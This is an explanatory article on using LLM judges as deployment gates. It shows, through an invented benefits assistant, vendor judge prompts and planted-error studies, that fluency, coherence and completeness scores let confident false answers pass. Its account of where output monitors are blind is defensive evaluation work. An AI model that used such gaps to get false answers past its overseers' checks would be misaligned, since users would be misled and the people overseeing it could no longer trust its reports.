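# Fluency and completeness scores as stand-ins for correctness in AI deployment gates

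## How a deployment gate uses quality scores

Organisations that use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text, to answer the public's questions rarely have the staff to read every answer before it goes out, so many have a program grade the answers instead. A runtime scorer is a program or model that scores an AI system's answers while the system is in use. A deployment gate is a rule that uses the score to release, block or reroute an answer, or to admit or withdraw a whole model. The scorer is often an LLM judge, a second language model instructed to score or compare the first model's output.

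Fluency and completeness scores are usually called quality scores, but "quality" can mean several things. A text can be fluent, coherent and cover everything the user asked about while still stating something false. How well a gate keeps false statements from users therefore depends on what its scorer measures, which a team can find out only by testing.

### The benefits assistant

The recurring example here is an invented public agency that runs an assistant to answer questions about welfare benefits. For each question, the software searches the agency's guidance and gives the most relevant pages to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 800 (8%) are wrong and 9,200 are correct. The agency does not know these figures and would have to measure them. It worries most about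 confident errors, which are false claims stated without any sign of doubt, because claimants have no reason to check them.

An error rate of 8% is realistic. GOV.UK Chat, a similar assistant run by the British government, answers questions on tax, benefits and visas from official guidance. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), its accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors often marked an answer as inaccurate because it dealt with only part of the question, so the remaining 10% of answers were not all false.

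### From answer to score

After the assistant writes an answer to a claimant's question, the software holds the answer back and sends it to the judge model, along with the question and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The judge model returns a number, often with a sentence or two of reasons, and the software compares the number with a threshold. If the answer reaches the threshold, it goes to the claimant. If it falls short, the software blocks it, passes it to a member of staff, or releases it anyway and keeps a record, depending on what the agency has chosen.

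LiteLLM, a program that relays requests between applications and language models, includes a ready-made quality scorer. According to LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, the judge model scores each criterion from 0 to 100 and returns those scores with their weighted average. The default threshold for the average is 80. In the sample configuration, helpfulness, which includes correctness, carries 60% of the weight and tone carries 40%. An answer with a perfect tone score therefore needs only 67 for helpfulness to pass, since 0.6 × 67 + 0.4 × 100 = 80.2. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes fields, avoids this problem for whole systems by requiring each system to clear a threshold on every dimension before release, because an average can hide a failure on one.

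If the call to the judge model fails or its reply is unreadable, LiteLLM logs a warning and releases the answer without a passing score.

### Where the gate stands

GOV.UK Chat has a gate like the one just described, which decides on each answer. According to the Government Digital Service's public record of the tool from October 2025, a second language model checks each answer for unwanted advice, language, tone and quality, and the user sees only answers that pass. The agency assesses accuracy separately, using manual review and test questions that have an "ideal answer". This division is sensible, and it means that the gate was never meant to certify answers as true.

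Some practitioners doubt that a judge model belongs in this position. hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs*, an entry in a question-and-answer guide to LLM evaluation, says one would "almost never" put a slow or inconsistent judge model between the answer and the user. The guide recommends fast checks before the user receives the answer and slower scoring afterward.

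A release gate decides whether a new version of the whole system goes into service. The team runs the new version on a set of test questions and looks at the totals. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes one for a marketing assistant, with five thresholds:

- at least 80% of test tasks succeed;
- at least 90% of multi-turn research tasks keep their context;
- 95% of responses arrive within 15 seconds;
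- at least 95% of safety tests pass;
- at least 80% of the answers that need evidence cite some.

The gate approves a version that meets all five thresholds and rejects one that scores below 70% of the threshold on any measure. A person decides on anything in between. Over 38 test runs, the gate rejected two versions, and it would have approved both without the measure for cited evidence. However, that measure checks whether an answer cites a source, and an answer that does can still be wrong.

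In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) give their release gate four outcomes: promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. The last separates missing scores from bad ones, and under their rules missing evidence can never lead to promotion. They also tested the judge models on 1,200 answers labelled for whether the supplied documents supported them. They measured the probability that a judge model scores a randomly chosen supported answer above a randomly chosen unsupported one, where 0.5 is chance. A cheap model, gpt-4.1-nano, reached only 0.603, although all its replies were in the right format. The larger gpt-4o reached 0.783, with a range from 0.62 to 0.88 across subject areas. Both models are old and newer ones may well do better, but the spread between subjects is a reason to test a judge model on one's own material. Zeloni and colleagues require such a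 test before a judge's scores can influence a decision.

The third place for a gate is after deployment. A withdrawal gate tracks a model's average score and takes the model out of use when the average falls too low. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents an open-source version called govllm. A model starts in a test zone and enters production after a person approves it. If its score later drops below the threshold, govllm quarantines it automatically. Dussert has not validated the quarantine on production data. The judges were also weak. Four small models answered yes-or-no questions on 49 annotated cases and agreed with the expected answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, compared with about half for random guessing.

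Some commercial products offer a milder form of gate, in which a score can set off an alarm and a person then decides what to do. AWS's *Evaluation types* explains that customers of Amazon's cloud division can score a share of live sessions, for example 10%. AWS's *Agent details* adds that they can set an alarm for when a score crosses a chosen threshold.

### Five qualities of an answer

The usefulness of all these gates depends on which quality the score measures. For example, a claimant might ask the benefits assistant how much she can earn while claiming carer's support, and whether she must report a pay rise. The assistant might reply: "You can earn up to £150 a week after tax and still claim carer's support. If you earn more than £150, your payments will stop. You must report any pay rise within 14 days."

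The guidance page that the software supplied does give £150 and 14 days. But the limit went up to £165 in April, and nobody has updated the page. (The benefit and the amounts are invented.)

| Quality | Definition | The answer on carer's support |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | How natural and grammatical the text is | Perfect: three plain sentences |
| Coherence | How well the parts follow from and agree with one another | Perfect: the limit and the consequence of passing it fit together |
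| Completeness | How much of what the user asked for the answer covers | Perfect: it deals with earnings and with reporting |
| Groundedness | Whether the supplied documents support the answer's claims | Perfect: every claim is on the page |
| Correctness | Whether the claims are true and answer the question | Fails: the limit is £165 |

A carer who earns £160 a week might give up a payment she is entitled to because of this answer. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) reports a similar case from staff at Britain's Department for Business and Trade. A Google AI summary said in plain English, with nothing in the wording to warn the reader, that setting up a charity costs £40 by post or £13 online. Staff compared these figures with the fees for incorporating a company, which have been £124 by post and £100 online since 1 February 2026.

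The outdated page also causes trouble for a withdrawal gate. When the limit changed, every answer that drew on the page became wrong, but the answers were still as well written and as faithful to the page as before, so an average of the first four qualities would not have changed.

Product documentation does not always use these terms the same way. Groundedness is sometimes called "faithfulness". In its list of scorers for the Foundry platform, Microsoft describes fluency and coherence much as the table does, but its completeness score compares the answer with a known right answer, which is a far more demanding test. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) treats groundedness, factual accuracy and factual completeness as three separate criteria. It defines factual accuracy as agreement with GOV.UK sources, so an answer that repeated a mistake from a published page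 would presumably count as accurate.

### Why teams score something else

The most direct way for the agency to score correctness is to compare each answer with a reference answer it knows to be right. Before release, staff can write reference answers for a fixed list of test questions. In live use, the questions are new and the agency has no reference answers for them. LangChain's *Evaluation concepts*, a guide from a maker of tools for LLM applications, therefore tells developers that scorers on live traffic must work without the correct answer. Substitutes such as relevance can do this, since the fit between a question and its answer can be scored from those two texts alone. Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications* recommends relevance for live traffic for this reason, but warns that it measures neither correctness nor groundedness.

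*PoQ-Judge* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much a scorer loses without a reference answer. The paper studies networks that pay computer owners according to the quality of the answers their machines produce. A score based on similarity to a reference answer had a correlation of 0.733 with the paper's measure of true quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Two existing models that worked without a reference answer had correlations of 0.331 and −0.363, and the negative figure means that worse answers tended to get higher scores. Tian and colleagues trained a small judge model for the task, which reached 0.747 and takes about 15 milliseconds per answer.

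The small judge may not solve this problem, because it learned from scores that another language model had assigned, and the measure of "true" quality was itself a stand-in. For summaries, that measure was word overlap with a reference text, and the correlation dropped to 0.199. Tian and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to that measure. If they are right, the 0.199 is weak evidence of how good or bad the judge is.

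Checking the facts by hand is slow. If a benefits expert needed five minutes per answer, checking 10,000 answers a day would take more than 800 hours of work, or over a hundred full-time staff. In GOV.UK Chat's web pilot, users asked 23,838 questions and the team scored 1,084 question-answer pairs by hand, about one for every 22 questions. Checking by machine costs less, but each judgement still needs at least one more call to a model. TrueFoundry's *Online Evaluation and Quality Monitoring at the Gateway*, a vendor's blog post, warns that scoring all traffic can cost nearly as much as the traffic itself, and suggests scoring a sample. A sample can be enough for a gate that decides whether to withdraw a system, but a gate on each answer has to score every answer.

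Looking up every claim in an answer would also make users wait longer, whereas a fluency score can be computed from the text alone. GOV.UK Chat already takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and satisfaction rose in tests when the team simulated faster answers.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

A fluency or completeness score can still identify many wrong answers if those answers also tend to be clumsy or incomplete. Two rates measure how well it separates wrong answers from correct ones. A scorer flags an answer when it scores it below the threshold. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the scorer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. If the benefits assistant's scorer flagged 400 of the 800 wrong answers and 920 of the 9,200 correct ones, its catch rate would be 50% and its false alarm rate 10%.

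The catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. A scorer that flags every answer has a rate of 100% on both, and one that flags a random tenth of answers has about 10% on both. The acceptable number of false alarms for a given catch rate depends on the use. According to the guide on hamel.dev, a missed error may do more harm than a blocked good answer in medical advice, while the reverse may be true in creative writing. Benefits advice seems closer to medicine, though a claimant also loses something when the gate blocks a correct answer.

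For a gate's scorer to be useful against confident errors, its catch rate on them must be clearly higher than its false alarm rate. If its catch rate on wrong answers in general only equals its false alarm rate, the score carries no information about correctness, and 8% of the answers that pass the gate will be wrong, the same share as before the gate.

A scorer that rewards polish may give a well-written wrong answer a higher score than a clumsy but correct one. If that happens often enough, the gate blocks a larger share of the correct answers (the false alarm rate) than of the wrong ones (the catch rate), and the answers that reach claimants are wrong more often than the assistant's answers as a whole.

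## Reading a scorer's instructions to see what it measures

The cheapest way to find out what a runtime scorer measures is to read the prompt that its judge model receives. A judge prompt usually has three parts:

- slots, which the software fills with the question, the answer and sometimes other texts;
- criteria, which list what the judge should look for and what it should ignore;
- a scale, which describes the kind of answer that earns each mark.

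For factual errors, the input slots in the judge's prompt matter most. A judge that receives only a question and an answer can check a date or an amount only against what it learned in training, which may not include a benefits agency's current deadlines. The scale also matters because the judge has to pick a mark from it, so a criterion that none of the marks reflects may have little effect.

If nothing in the prompt concerns truth, a team has no good reason to expect the score to catch false statements, although the judge may still mark down obvious ones. If the prompt includes truth as a criterion, the team still needs a planted-error test (putting known errors into good answers to see whether the score drops) to find out whether the judge can recognise errors.

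### Amazon Bedrock's judge prompts

Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service through which customers run language models. According to AWS's *Evaluate model performance using another LLM as a judge*, a team supplies test prompts, one model answers them, and a second model, the judge, scores the answers. This process suits a release gate better than a gate on each live answer. AWS publishes the full prompts its judges use.

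The wording depends on the judge model and the kind of job. A model job scores a model's answers to prompts, while a RAG job scores answers that a system wrote from retrieved passages. For Claude Opus 4.5, AWS lists the judge prompts for model jobs in *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5* and those for RAG jobs on a second page with the same title. For Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, they are in *Amazon Nova Micro* and its counterpart for RAG jobs.

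**Coherence.** For Claude Opus 4.5, AWS tells the judge to evaluate "the soundness of the reasoning, not the soundness of the claims". AWS also tells it to automatically give the top mark (2 out of 2 in a RAG job, 4 out of 4 in a model job) to an answer that "simply presents facts" and draws no conclusions. Much of what a benefits assistant writes only states facts, such as an amount, a date or the name of a form. A judge that follows the prompt gives these answers a perfect score whether they are true or false.

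Nova Micro's prompt for model jobs has the same default. In RAG jobs, AWS tells Nova Micro to give even a "completely off-topic" answer a high rating if it is logically coherent. The RAG prompt also has a "not applicable" verdict, which produces no score, for exchanges that contain no argument. Leaving the score out seems more accurate than giving an automatic top mark, but the gate then needs a rule for missing scores. If it released unscored answers, as LiteLLM does after a failed call to the judge, every plain statement of fact would pass the gate.

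**Completeness.** Bedrock has separate completeness prompts for evaluations with and without a reference answer. In the reference-answer prompt for Nova Micro model jobs, AWS tells the judge to "focus on completeness, not accuracy or truthfulness" and to credit an answer that addresses the question "even if the information provided is incorrect". This instruction is odd because the judge could check the facts against the reference answer. In the corresponding prompts for Claude Opus 4.5, AWS tells the judge to look for information in the reference answer that is missing from the response. Under that wording, the judge would probably treat a response with a wrong date as missing the correct one.

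The version without a reference answer is the same for both judge models in model jobs and for Nova Micro in RAG jobs. Its only mention of accuracy is that, for factual questions, the judge should check that the answer includes the requested information "accurately and completely". But the judge receives only the question and the answer, and none of the five marks on the scale mentions accuracy. To get the top mark, an answer must address the main request fully, with a suitable level of detail.

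Claude Opus 4.5's version for RAG jobs leaves out accuracy. It also instructs the judge to treat an answer that says it lacks information as complete "regardless of whether that is true or not". This is presumably to avoid penalizing a model for declining to guess. But if the benefits assistant's search software broke down and the assistant told every claimant that it did not have enough information, its completeness score would be perfect. A withdrawal gate that relied on this score would leave the assistant in service.

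In RAG jobs, AWS calls groundedness **faithfulness**. The judge compares the answer with the retrieved passages. Both judge models are instructed to ignore other mistakes, including "untruthful answers".

The faithfulness score from a model job measures something different. The template has no slot for retrieved passages, and AWS allows the model to use its own knowledge, "even if its claims are not verifiable", unless the answer contradicts the prompt or the task calls for an answer based on a supplied text. If the prompt is only a question, almost any answer counts as faithful, so a high score is not evidence that the answers are based on the agency's guidance.

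The **correctness** scorer does concern truth. If the team supplies a reference answer, the judge compares the response with it. For Claude Opus 4.5, AWS adds that an answer is correct even if it "is not truthful, as long as it aligns with the ground truth". The agency would have to update its reference answers whenever a rule changed, or the scorer would give outdated answers higher scores than current ones.

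When a RAG job has no reference answer, the judge receives the question, the answer and the retrieved passages. It can therefore check the answer against the passages, although AWS describes this version as based on "general knowledge".

In a model job without a reference answer, the judge receives only the question and the answer. According to its prompt, however, it will also get a "reference response", and a correct answer should contain the same information. The template has no slot for a reference response, so the wording looks like a leftover from the version that includes one. The prompts for Nova Micro and Claude Opus 4.5 both have this flaw. A capable judge may use its own knowledge instead, but a team should test this score before relying on it.

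Bedrock also scores helpfulness, which a team could easily take to include truth. AWS gives the judge twelve factors to consider, such as clarity, tone, length and whether the answer is interesting. The factor closest to truth is whether the answer anticipates the user's needs, and AWS lists "dubious facts" as one example.

### One false deadline, scored by each rubric

Suppose a claimant asks the benefits assistant for the last day to claim a winter heating payment. The assistant replies, "The last day to claim the winter heating payment is 31 March," but the deadline is 31 January. A claimant who believes the answer may apply in February and get nothing. (The payment and dates are invented.)

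The assistant could have made this mistake in two ways. The guidance page may give 31 January and the model got it wrong, or the page may still give last year's deadline of 31 March and the model copied it. The table shows the score that Claude Opus 4.5 should give in a RAG job if it follows its instructions. The reference answer, where there is one, gives 31 January.

| Bedrock scorer | Page gives 31 January | Outdated page gives 31 March |
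|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 2 out of 2 | 2 out of 2 |
| Completeness, no reference answer | 4 out of 4 | 4 out of 4 |
| Faithfulness | 0 out of 4 | 4 out of 4 |
| Correctness, no reference answer | 0 out of 2 | Probably 2 out of 2 |
| Completeness, with reference answer | Probably 0 out of 4 | Probably 0 out of 4 |
| Correctness, with reference answer | 0 out of 2 | 0 out of 2 |

The answer gets full marks for coherence because it states a fact without making an argument, and for completeness because the claimant asked for one date and received one. Its faithfulness score depends entirely on whether it matches the page. Its score for correctness without a reference answer probably does too, since the judge receives no evidence besides the passages and is unlikely to have learned the agency's deadlines in training.

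The completeness score with a reference answer is less certain. The claimant needed only the date 31 January, which the answer does not contain, so "none of the necessary information" seems to fit. A lenient judge might still decide that the answer covers the same points as the reference.

Some of these marks would change with a different judge model or job. Nova Micro should return no coherence score in a RAG job, because neither the question nor the answer involves an argument. In a model job with a reference answer, Nova Micro should give the false deadline 4 out of 4 for completeness, because its instructions exclude accuracy. The same answer could score 4 or 0 on "completeness", depending on the judge and job. If the team ran a model job with only the claimant's question as the prompt, faithfulness would also be 4 out of 4, and nobody could work out the correctness mark from the rubric.

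### Microsoft, AgentCore and Google

Microsoft says the coherence and fluency scorers in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, measure writing quality "independent of factual correctness". Both score answers from 1 to 5, with a default pass mark of 3. The fluency scorer receives only the answer, so it cannot measure whether the answer fits the question.

The heating payment answer is clear and grammatical, so it should pass both. But Microsoft warns that scores may be less reliable for answers under about 20 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes), and this one is probably shorter than that. Microsoft's definition of fluency also includes vocabulary range and sentence complexity, so an agency that wants short, plain sentences might see good answers lose marks.

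Foundry's other scorers take more inputs. According to Microsoft's list of required inputs, response completeness needs a reference answer, while relevance needs only the question and the answer. Groundedness can run on either the answer and the documents or the question and the answer. A team that supplies only the question and the answer should find out where the judge gets the documents. No scorer in Microsoft's overview is named "correctness". The closest are response completeness and several scores for similarity to a reference text.

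AgentCore is AWS's service for running AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Unlike the Bedrock jobs above, its scorers can run on live sessions. AWS's *class BuiltinEvaluator* defines correctness as whether the information in a response is "factually accurate", and lists faithfulness and coherence separately. These definitions are one line each, so a team should read the full prompts, which are on a page called Prompt templates, according to AWS's *Skill evaluators*.

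Faithfulness may also mean something different in AgentCore than in Bedrock. Classmethod's *I tried the On-demand evaluation of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations*, a walkthrough by a Japanese technology company, describes it as consistency with the conversation history. If a claimant mistakenly wrote "I think the deadline is 31 March" and the assistant agreed, the answer would be false but consistent with the conversation. A similar scorer in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, compares the answer with earlier messages and the results of the agent's tools. According to Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator*, an answer passes with a score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The verdict "Neutral/Mixed" presumably corresponds to 0.5, so an answer with mixed support would pass.

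Two of Google's rubrics mention accuracy but do not list it as a criterion. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* includes "accurate" information in its definition of text quality, but the five criteria for scoring it are coherence, fluency, instruction following, groundedness and verbosity. The criteria for question-answering quality are instruction following, groundedness, completeness and fluency. The word "wrong" appears only in the description of the lowest mark, which is for an answer that ignores the instructions, is wrong and is not grounded.

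Under this template, the heating payment answer should get 2 out of 5 if the prompt includes a page that gives 31 January, because that is the score for an answer that is "not fully grounded". If the page is outdated, the answer should get 5. It should also get 5 if the prompt includes no documents, since the groundedness criterion then does not apply. Without documents, a correct and complete answer that was "not very fluent" would get 4, so a judge that followed the rubric exactly would rank it below the fluent answer with the false deadline.

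Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics* describes a newer set of scorers. One of them, grounding, "checks for factuality and consistency", but only against the supplied context. The judge labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support. If any sentence is unsupported or contradictory, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score is the share of sentences that are supported or need no support, which must be all of them. The score is therefore always 0 or 1, although Google describes it as a range.

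Google's hallucination scorer for agents has almost the same description but no such rule. Its score is the share of sentences that are supported or need no support. A ten-sentence answer with one invented deadline would get 0.9 from the hallucination scorer and 0 from the grounding scorer. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 would release it on the first score and block it on the second.

Google recommends starting with "general quality" for most purposes. A model writes new criteria for each prompt, so no fixed rubric covers all prompts. A team can generate the criteria for its test prompts and read them before scoring. The criteria also come back with the score, so the team can read a sample and count how many concern facts.

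The table compares the main scorers. "Documents" are the pages or passages that the system supplied to the model.

| Scorer | What the judge receives | Is truth in the rubric? | Needs a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock coherence | Question, answer | No, AWS excludes it | No |
| Bedrock completeness | Question, answer, reference answer if supplied | Varies: excluded, absent or one mention | No, but can use one |
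| Bedrock faithfulness (RAG) | Answer, documents | No, AWS excludes it | No |
| Bedrock correctness (RAG) | Question, answer, and documents or reference answer | Yes | No, but can use one |
| AgentCore correctness | One turn of a conversation | Yes | Not for live sessions |
| AgentCore faithfulness | One turn and the conversation history | No, only support | No |
| Foundry fluency | Answer | No, Microsoft excludes it | No |
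| Foundry coherence | Question, answer | No, Microsoft excludes it | No |
| Foundry groundedness | Answer and documents, or question and answer | No, only support | No |
| Foundry relevance | Question, answer | Not in the short description | No |
| Foundry response completeness | Answer, reference answer | Through the reference answer | Yes |
| Google question-answering quality | Prompt with any documents, answer | Only in the lowest mark | No |
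| Google grounding | Prompt, answer, documents | No, only support | No |
| Google final response match | Prompt, answer, reference answer | Through the reference answer | Yes |

Only two of these scorers, both called correctness, directly check whether an answer is true. Two more need a reference answer, which the agency does not have for new questions. Splunk, a maker of monitoring software, makes the same distinction in its product. Its "correctness" scorer checks for factual mistakes without a reference answer. Its "ground truth adherence" scorer compares the answer with a reference, and Splunk recommends it mainly for experiments and test suites, not live monitoring.

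### Using a narrow score for what it measures

None of this makes the narrow scorers bad products. AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance* lists correctness, completeness, faithfulness and coherence as separate scores, and lets customers write their own. Microsoft states what its writing scorers leave out. The combination it suggests for RAG applications includes retrieval, groundedness, relevance and content safety, but omits fluency and coherence. *Evaluate models, prompts, and agents*, part of Microsoft's documentation for the code editor Visual Studio Code, also warns that evaluators "measure different properties".

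Separate scores also make it easier to find the cause of a mistake. If the heating payment answer scores 0 for faithfulness, the model has probably misread the page, and the engineers should look at the model or its prompt. If it scores 4 for faithfulness and 0 for correctness against a current reference answer, the page is probably out of date and needs correcting. A single score for general quality would drop in both cases without showing which repair was needed.

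Passing a gate built on coherence and completeness doesn't show that an answer is accurate, but loose labels make it easy for a team to describe it that way. An older Microsoft page on evaluation has a heading "Quality and accuracy", which it explains as how relevant and coherent a model's responses are. A manager who saw only that heading on a dashboard would reasonably believe that somebody had checked the facts.

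To avoid this, the agency can write down, for each score in its gate, which texts the judge receives and an example of a false answer that should lower the score. For coherence, that answer would have to contradict itself. For faithfulness, it would give a date that differs from the one on the page. If nobody can think of a plain false statement that should lower a score, the score can still help with style, but the agency should not count it as evidence of accuracy.

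The agency should also keep a copy of the instructions' exact wording, because providers revise their scorers. According to AWS's *Evaluators*, customers cannot modify AgentCore's built-in scorers, but AWS plans to keep improving them. Google's managed scorers use the latest version by default, though customers can keep using a particular version. If the average score changes after an update, the cause may be the new scorer rather than the assistant.

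If no built-in scorer fits, AgentCore customers can write their own judge prompt or run their own code as a scorer. The code can make exact checks and call other systems. For example, the agency could keep a list of deadlines and have a program check every date in an answer against it. This would catch the 31 March error even when the guidance page was wrong, provided someone had updated the list.

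## Testing a scorer with planted errors

A judge prompt describes what a score should measure, but the judge may not follow the prompt, or may check the facts incorrectly. A planted-error test shows whether the scorer flags wrong answers more often than correct ones. Because the team adds the errors, it knows which answers are wrong and doesn't have to wait for the assistant to make mistakes.

### Building the pairs

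The benefits agency could run the test in six steps:

1. Collect answers that the assistant has written, and have a benefits expert confirm that every claim in them is true.
2. Reword each answer without changing its meaning. The reworded answer is the control.
3. Copy the control and change one fact, such as an amount, the name of a form, or "can" to "cannot". Leave the style and length alone.
4. Have people check that each wrong copy is wrong and each control is still right.
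5. Shuffle the texts and send them to the scorer one at a time, with the same prompt and documents as in live use.
6. Count how many wrong copies and how many controls the scorer flags, and report both rates with confidence intervals.

The two texts in a pair differ in only one fact, so style and length cannot explain a difference in their scores. The agency should also score the original answers and compare them with the controls to see whether harmless rewording alone changes the score.

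Some planted errors are too easy to catch because they make the answer contradict itself. In an example from *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026), an answer dates the adoption of the Declaration of Independence to August 5, 1776, but still calls the holiday the Fourth of July. A judge could reject this answer without knowing the right date. According to *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), current models can find many factual errors when the surrounding text exposes them, but most errors in its test data required outside knowledge. A test full of self-contradicting answers would therefore make a scorer look better at checking facts than it is.

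A planted error should change the fact everywhere it appears. When Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted errors in source passages for *Eval-Pair Matrix*, they changed a 48% rise in attendance at basketball games to 35% and had a model rewrite every passage that stated or implied the old figure.

The error should also matter to the user. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a paper on medical answers, used a language model to check that each planted error was of the intended type, fitted the sentence grammatically and could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Clinicians then reviewed the results. For the benefits agency, this would mean planting errors such as a wrong deadline rather than a wrong founding date for the agency.

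Rewordings meant to be harmless need checking too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, had a model pad sentences with filler, and it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Human readers judged that the padding had changed the claim's strength in 67.4% of 46 cases. Rewriting the instructions three times did not stop this, but an automatic search for such phrases reduced the share to 10.9%. If the team had kept the padded sentences as controls, it would have counted some justified objections as false alarms.

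Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 25 apparent false alarms by hand and found no genuine ones. Each was another real error, a labelling mistake or an unclear case. The agency should therefore read the controls that its scorer flags before calculating a false alarm rate.

The test should also be blind, so the judge should see one text at a time, with no hint that it contains an error. A model other than the judge should plant the errors, because a judge may share blind spots with the model that wrote them. Chen and colleagues used separate model families to write, check and judge the edits, and had people decide whether the edits changed the correct verdict.

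### An example with 200 pairs

Suppose the agency makes 200 pairs and tests two scorers on them. One is a completeness score, and the other is a correctness score whose judge sees the current guidance. The figures are invented, and the brackets give 95% Wilson confidence intervals.

| | Completeness score | Correctness score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong copies flagged (catch rate) | 18 of 200, or 9% (6–14%) | 130 of 200, or 65% (58–71%) |
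| Controls flagged (false alarm rate) | 14 of 200, or 7% (4–11%) | 16 of 200, or 8% (5–13%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Pairs with only the wrong copy flagged | 6 | 116 |
| Pairs with only the control flagged | 2 | 2 |

The completeness score flagged both texts in 12 pairs, presumably because they left out something the user had asked for. It flagged only the wrong copy in six other pairs and only the control in two. Eight tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time (this comparison is called McNemar's test), so the agency has no good evidence that the completeness score responds to false facts at all. The correctness score clearly does, although it missed 70 of the 200 errors.

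Two hundred pairs are enough to tell these scorers apart, but not to measure each kind of error precisely. If the agency planted 50 wrong deadlines and the scorer caught 25, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would run from 37% to 63%. An agency that worries mainly about deadlines should plant more wrong ones.

A score can also fall without crossing the gate's threshold. If the threshold is 80 and a false deadline lowers the score from 95 to 88, the judge may have detected the error, but the gate still releases the answer. The agency should record both how often the wrong copy scores lower than its control and how often the gate would stop it. Some published studies count any drop in the score as a success, so their detection rates can be higher than the share of errors a gate would stop.

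Finally, the judge may flag a wrong answer for an unrelated reason. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a second model read each judge's explanation and checked whether it identified the planted error. A general remark that the other answer was more accurate did not count, nor did a complaint about something else. If the explanations for 30 of the 130 flagged answers mentioned only tone, the agency would have evidence that the scorer recognised 100 errors, or 50%.

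### The FBI study

Researchers were planting errors to test automatic scores before LLM judges became common. Gharsallah and colleagues describe a 2021 study, *GO FIGURE*, which put increasing numbers of errors into summaries. ROUGE, a widely used measure of word overlap, sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more errors.

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, applied the method to LLM judges on a large scale. Their test, FBI, has 2,400 altered answers, of which 1,884 contain errors from 22 categories and 516 have only harmless changes. GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, wrote the original answers and the errors, and graduate students checked the altered versions. On average, the five judge models in the study missed the loss of quality in more than half of the cases.

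The table shows the share of factual errors that GPT-4-Turbo missed when it scored one answer at a time without a reference answer. Doddapaneni and colleagues counted an error as missed if the model did not lower the score.

| Planted error | Score only | With explanation | Explanation and rubric | Told to look for made-up content | Rubric and made-up content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar but wrong fact | 56% | 51% | 64% | 69% | 70% |
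| Wrong name | 67% | 51% | 67% | 66% | 69% |
| Added false fact | 65% | 56% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| Wrong number | 70% | 59% | 77% | 76% | 80% |
| Fact reversed | 57% | 46% | 65% | 65% | 69% |
| Key fact removed | 94% | 64% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| **All factual errors** | **67%** | **54%** | **73%** | **74%** | **76%** |
| Harmless changes that moved the score | 17% | 29% | 4% | 4% | 3% |

Surprisingly, the judge missed more factual errors when its instructions told it to look for made-up content. The plain request for a score and an explanation had the lowest miss rate, 54%, but under that prompt the judge also changed its score for 29% of the harmless versions (bottom row). Balanced accuracy is about 0.585 for this prompt and 0.615 for the rubric, so the rubric may be slightly better, though the comparison is rough because the harmless versions cover other kinds of question too. A team that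 had tested only wrong answers would have picked the plain prompt without seeing that it made the judge more likely to change its score for harmless versions.

GPT-4-Turbo did somewhat better when it compared the two versions side by side, but it still missed between 42% and 63% of factual errors, depending on the prompt. A reference answer helped far more. With one, it gave a perfect score to only 11% of the factually wrong answers, but it also denied a perfect score to 37% of the harmless versions. Llama 3 70B, an open model, caught nearly all the wrong answers because it marked almost everything down. It gave a perfect score to just 1% of the wrong answers and 13% of the harmless ones.

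The FBI results also show that GPT-4-Turbo's general quality score responded much less to factual errors than to errors that damaged coherence. Under the prompt that asked for an explanation, the model missed 54% of the factual errors and 10% of the coherence errors.

Sometimes the judge's explanation mentioned the planted error, but the score did not drop. Doddapaneni and colleagues had another model search the explanations for such cases and found that counting them improved the results only slightly. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) found this mismatch often in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, when it judged records of AI agents at work, but not in Claude Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Dussert also reports it for the small judges in govllm. A gate uses only the score, so an agency should search its logs for answers that passed despite criticism in the explanation.

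### How newer judges perform

Judges have improved a lot since the FBI study. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items in which the judge must pick the objectively correct answer from two, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 67% of the time. GPT-4.1 reached 75%, GPT-5.4 reached 81%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 96%.

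Errors are harder to detect in live answers because the judge has no correct answer to compare with. It also cannot work out a benefits deadline as it might work out the solution to a mathematics problem. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that saw only the output had a balanced accuracy of 0.565, close to chance.

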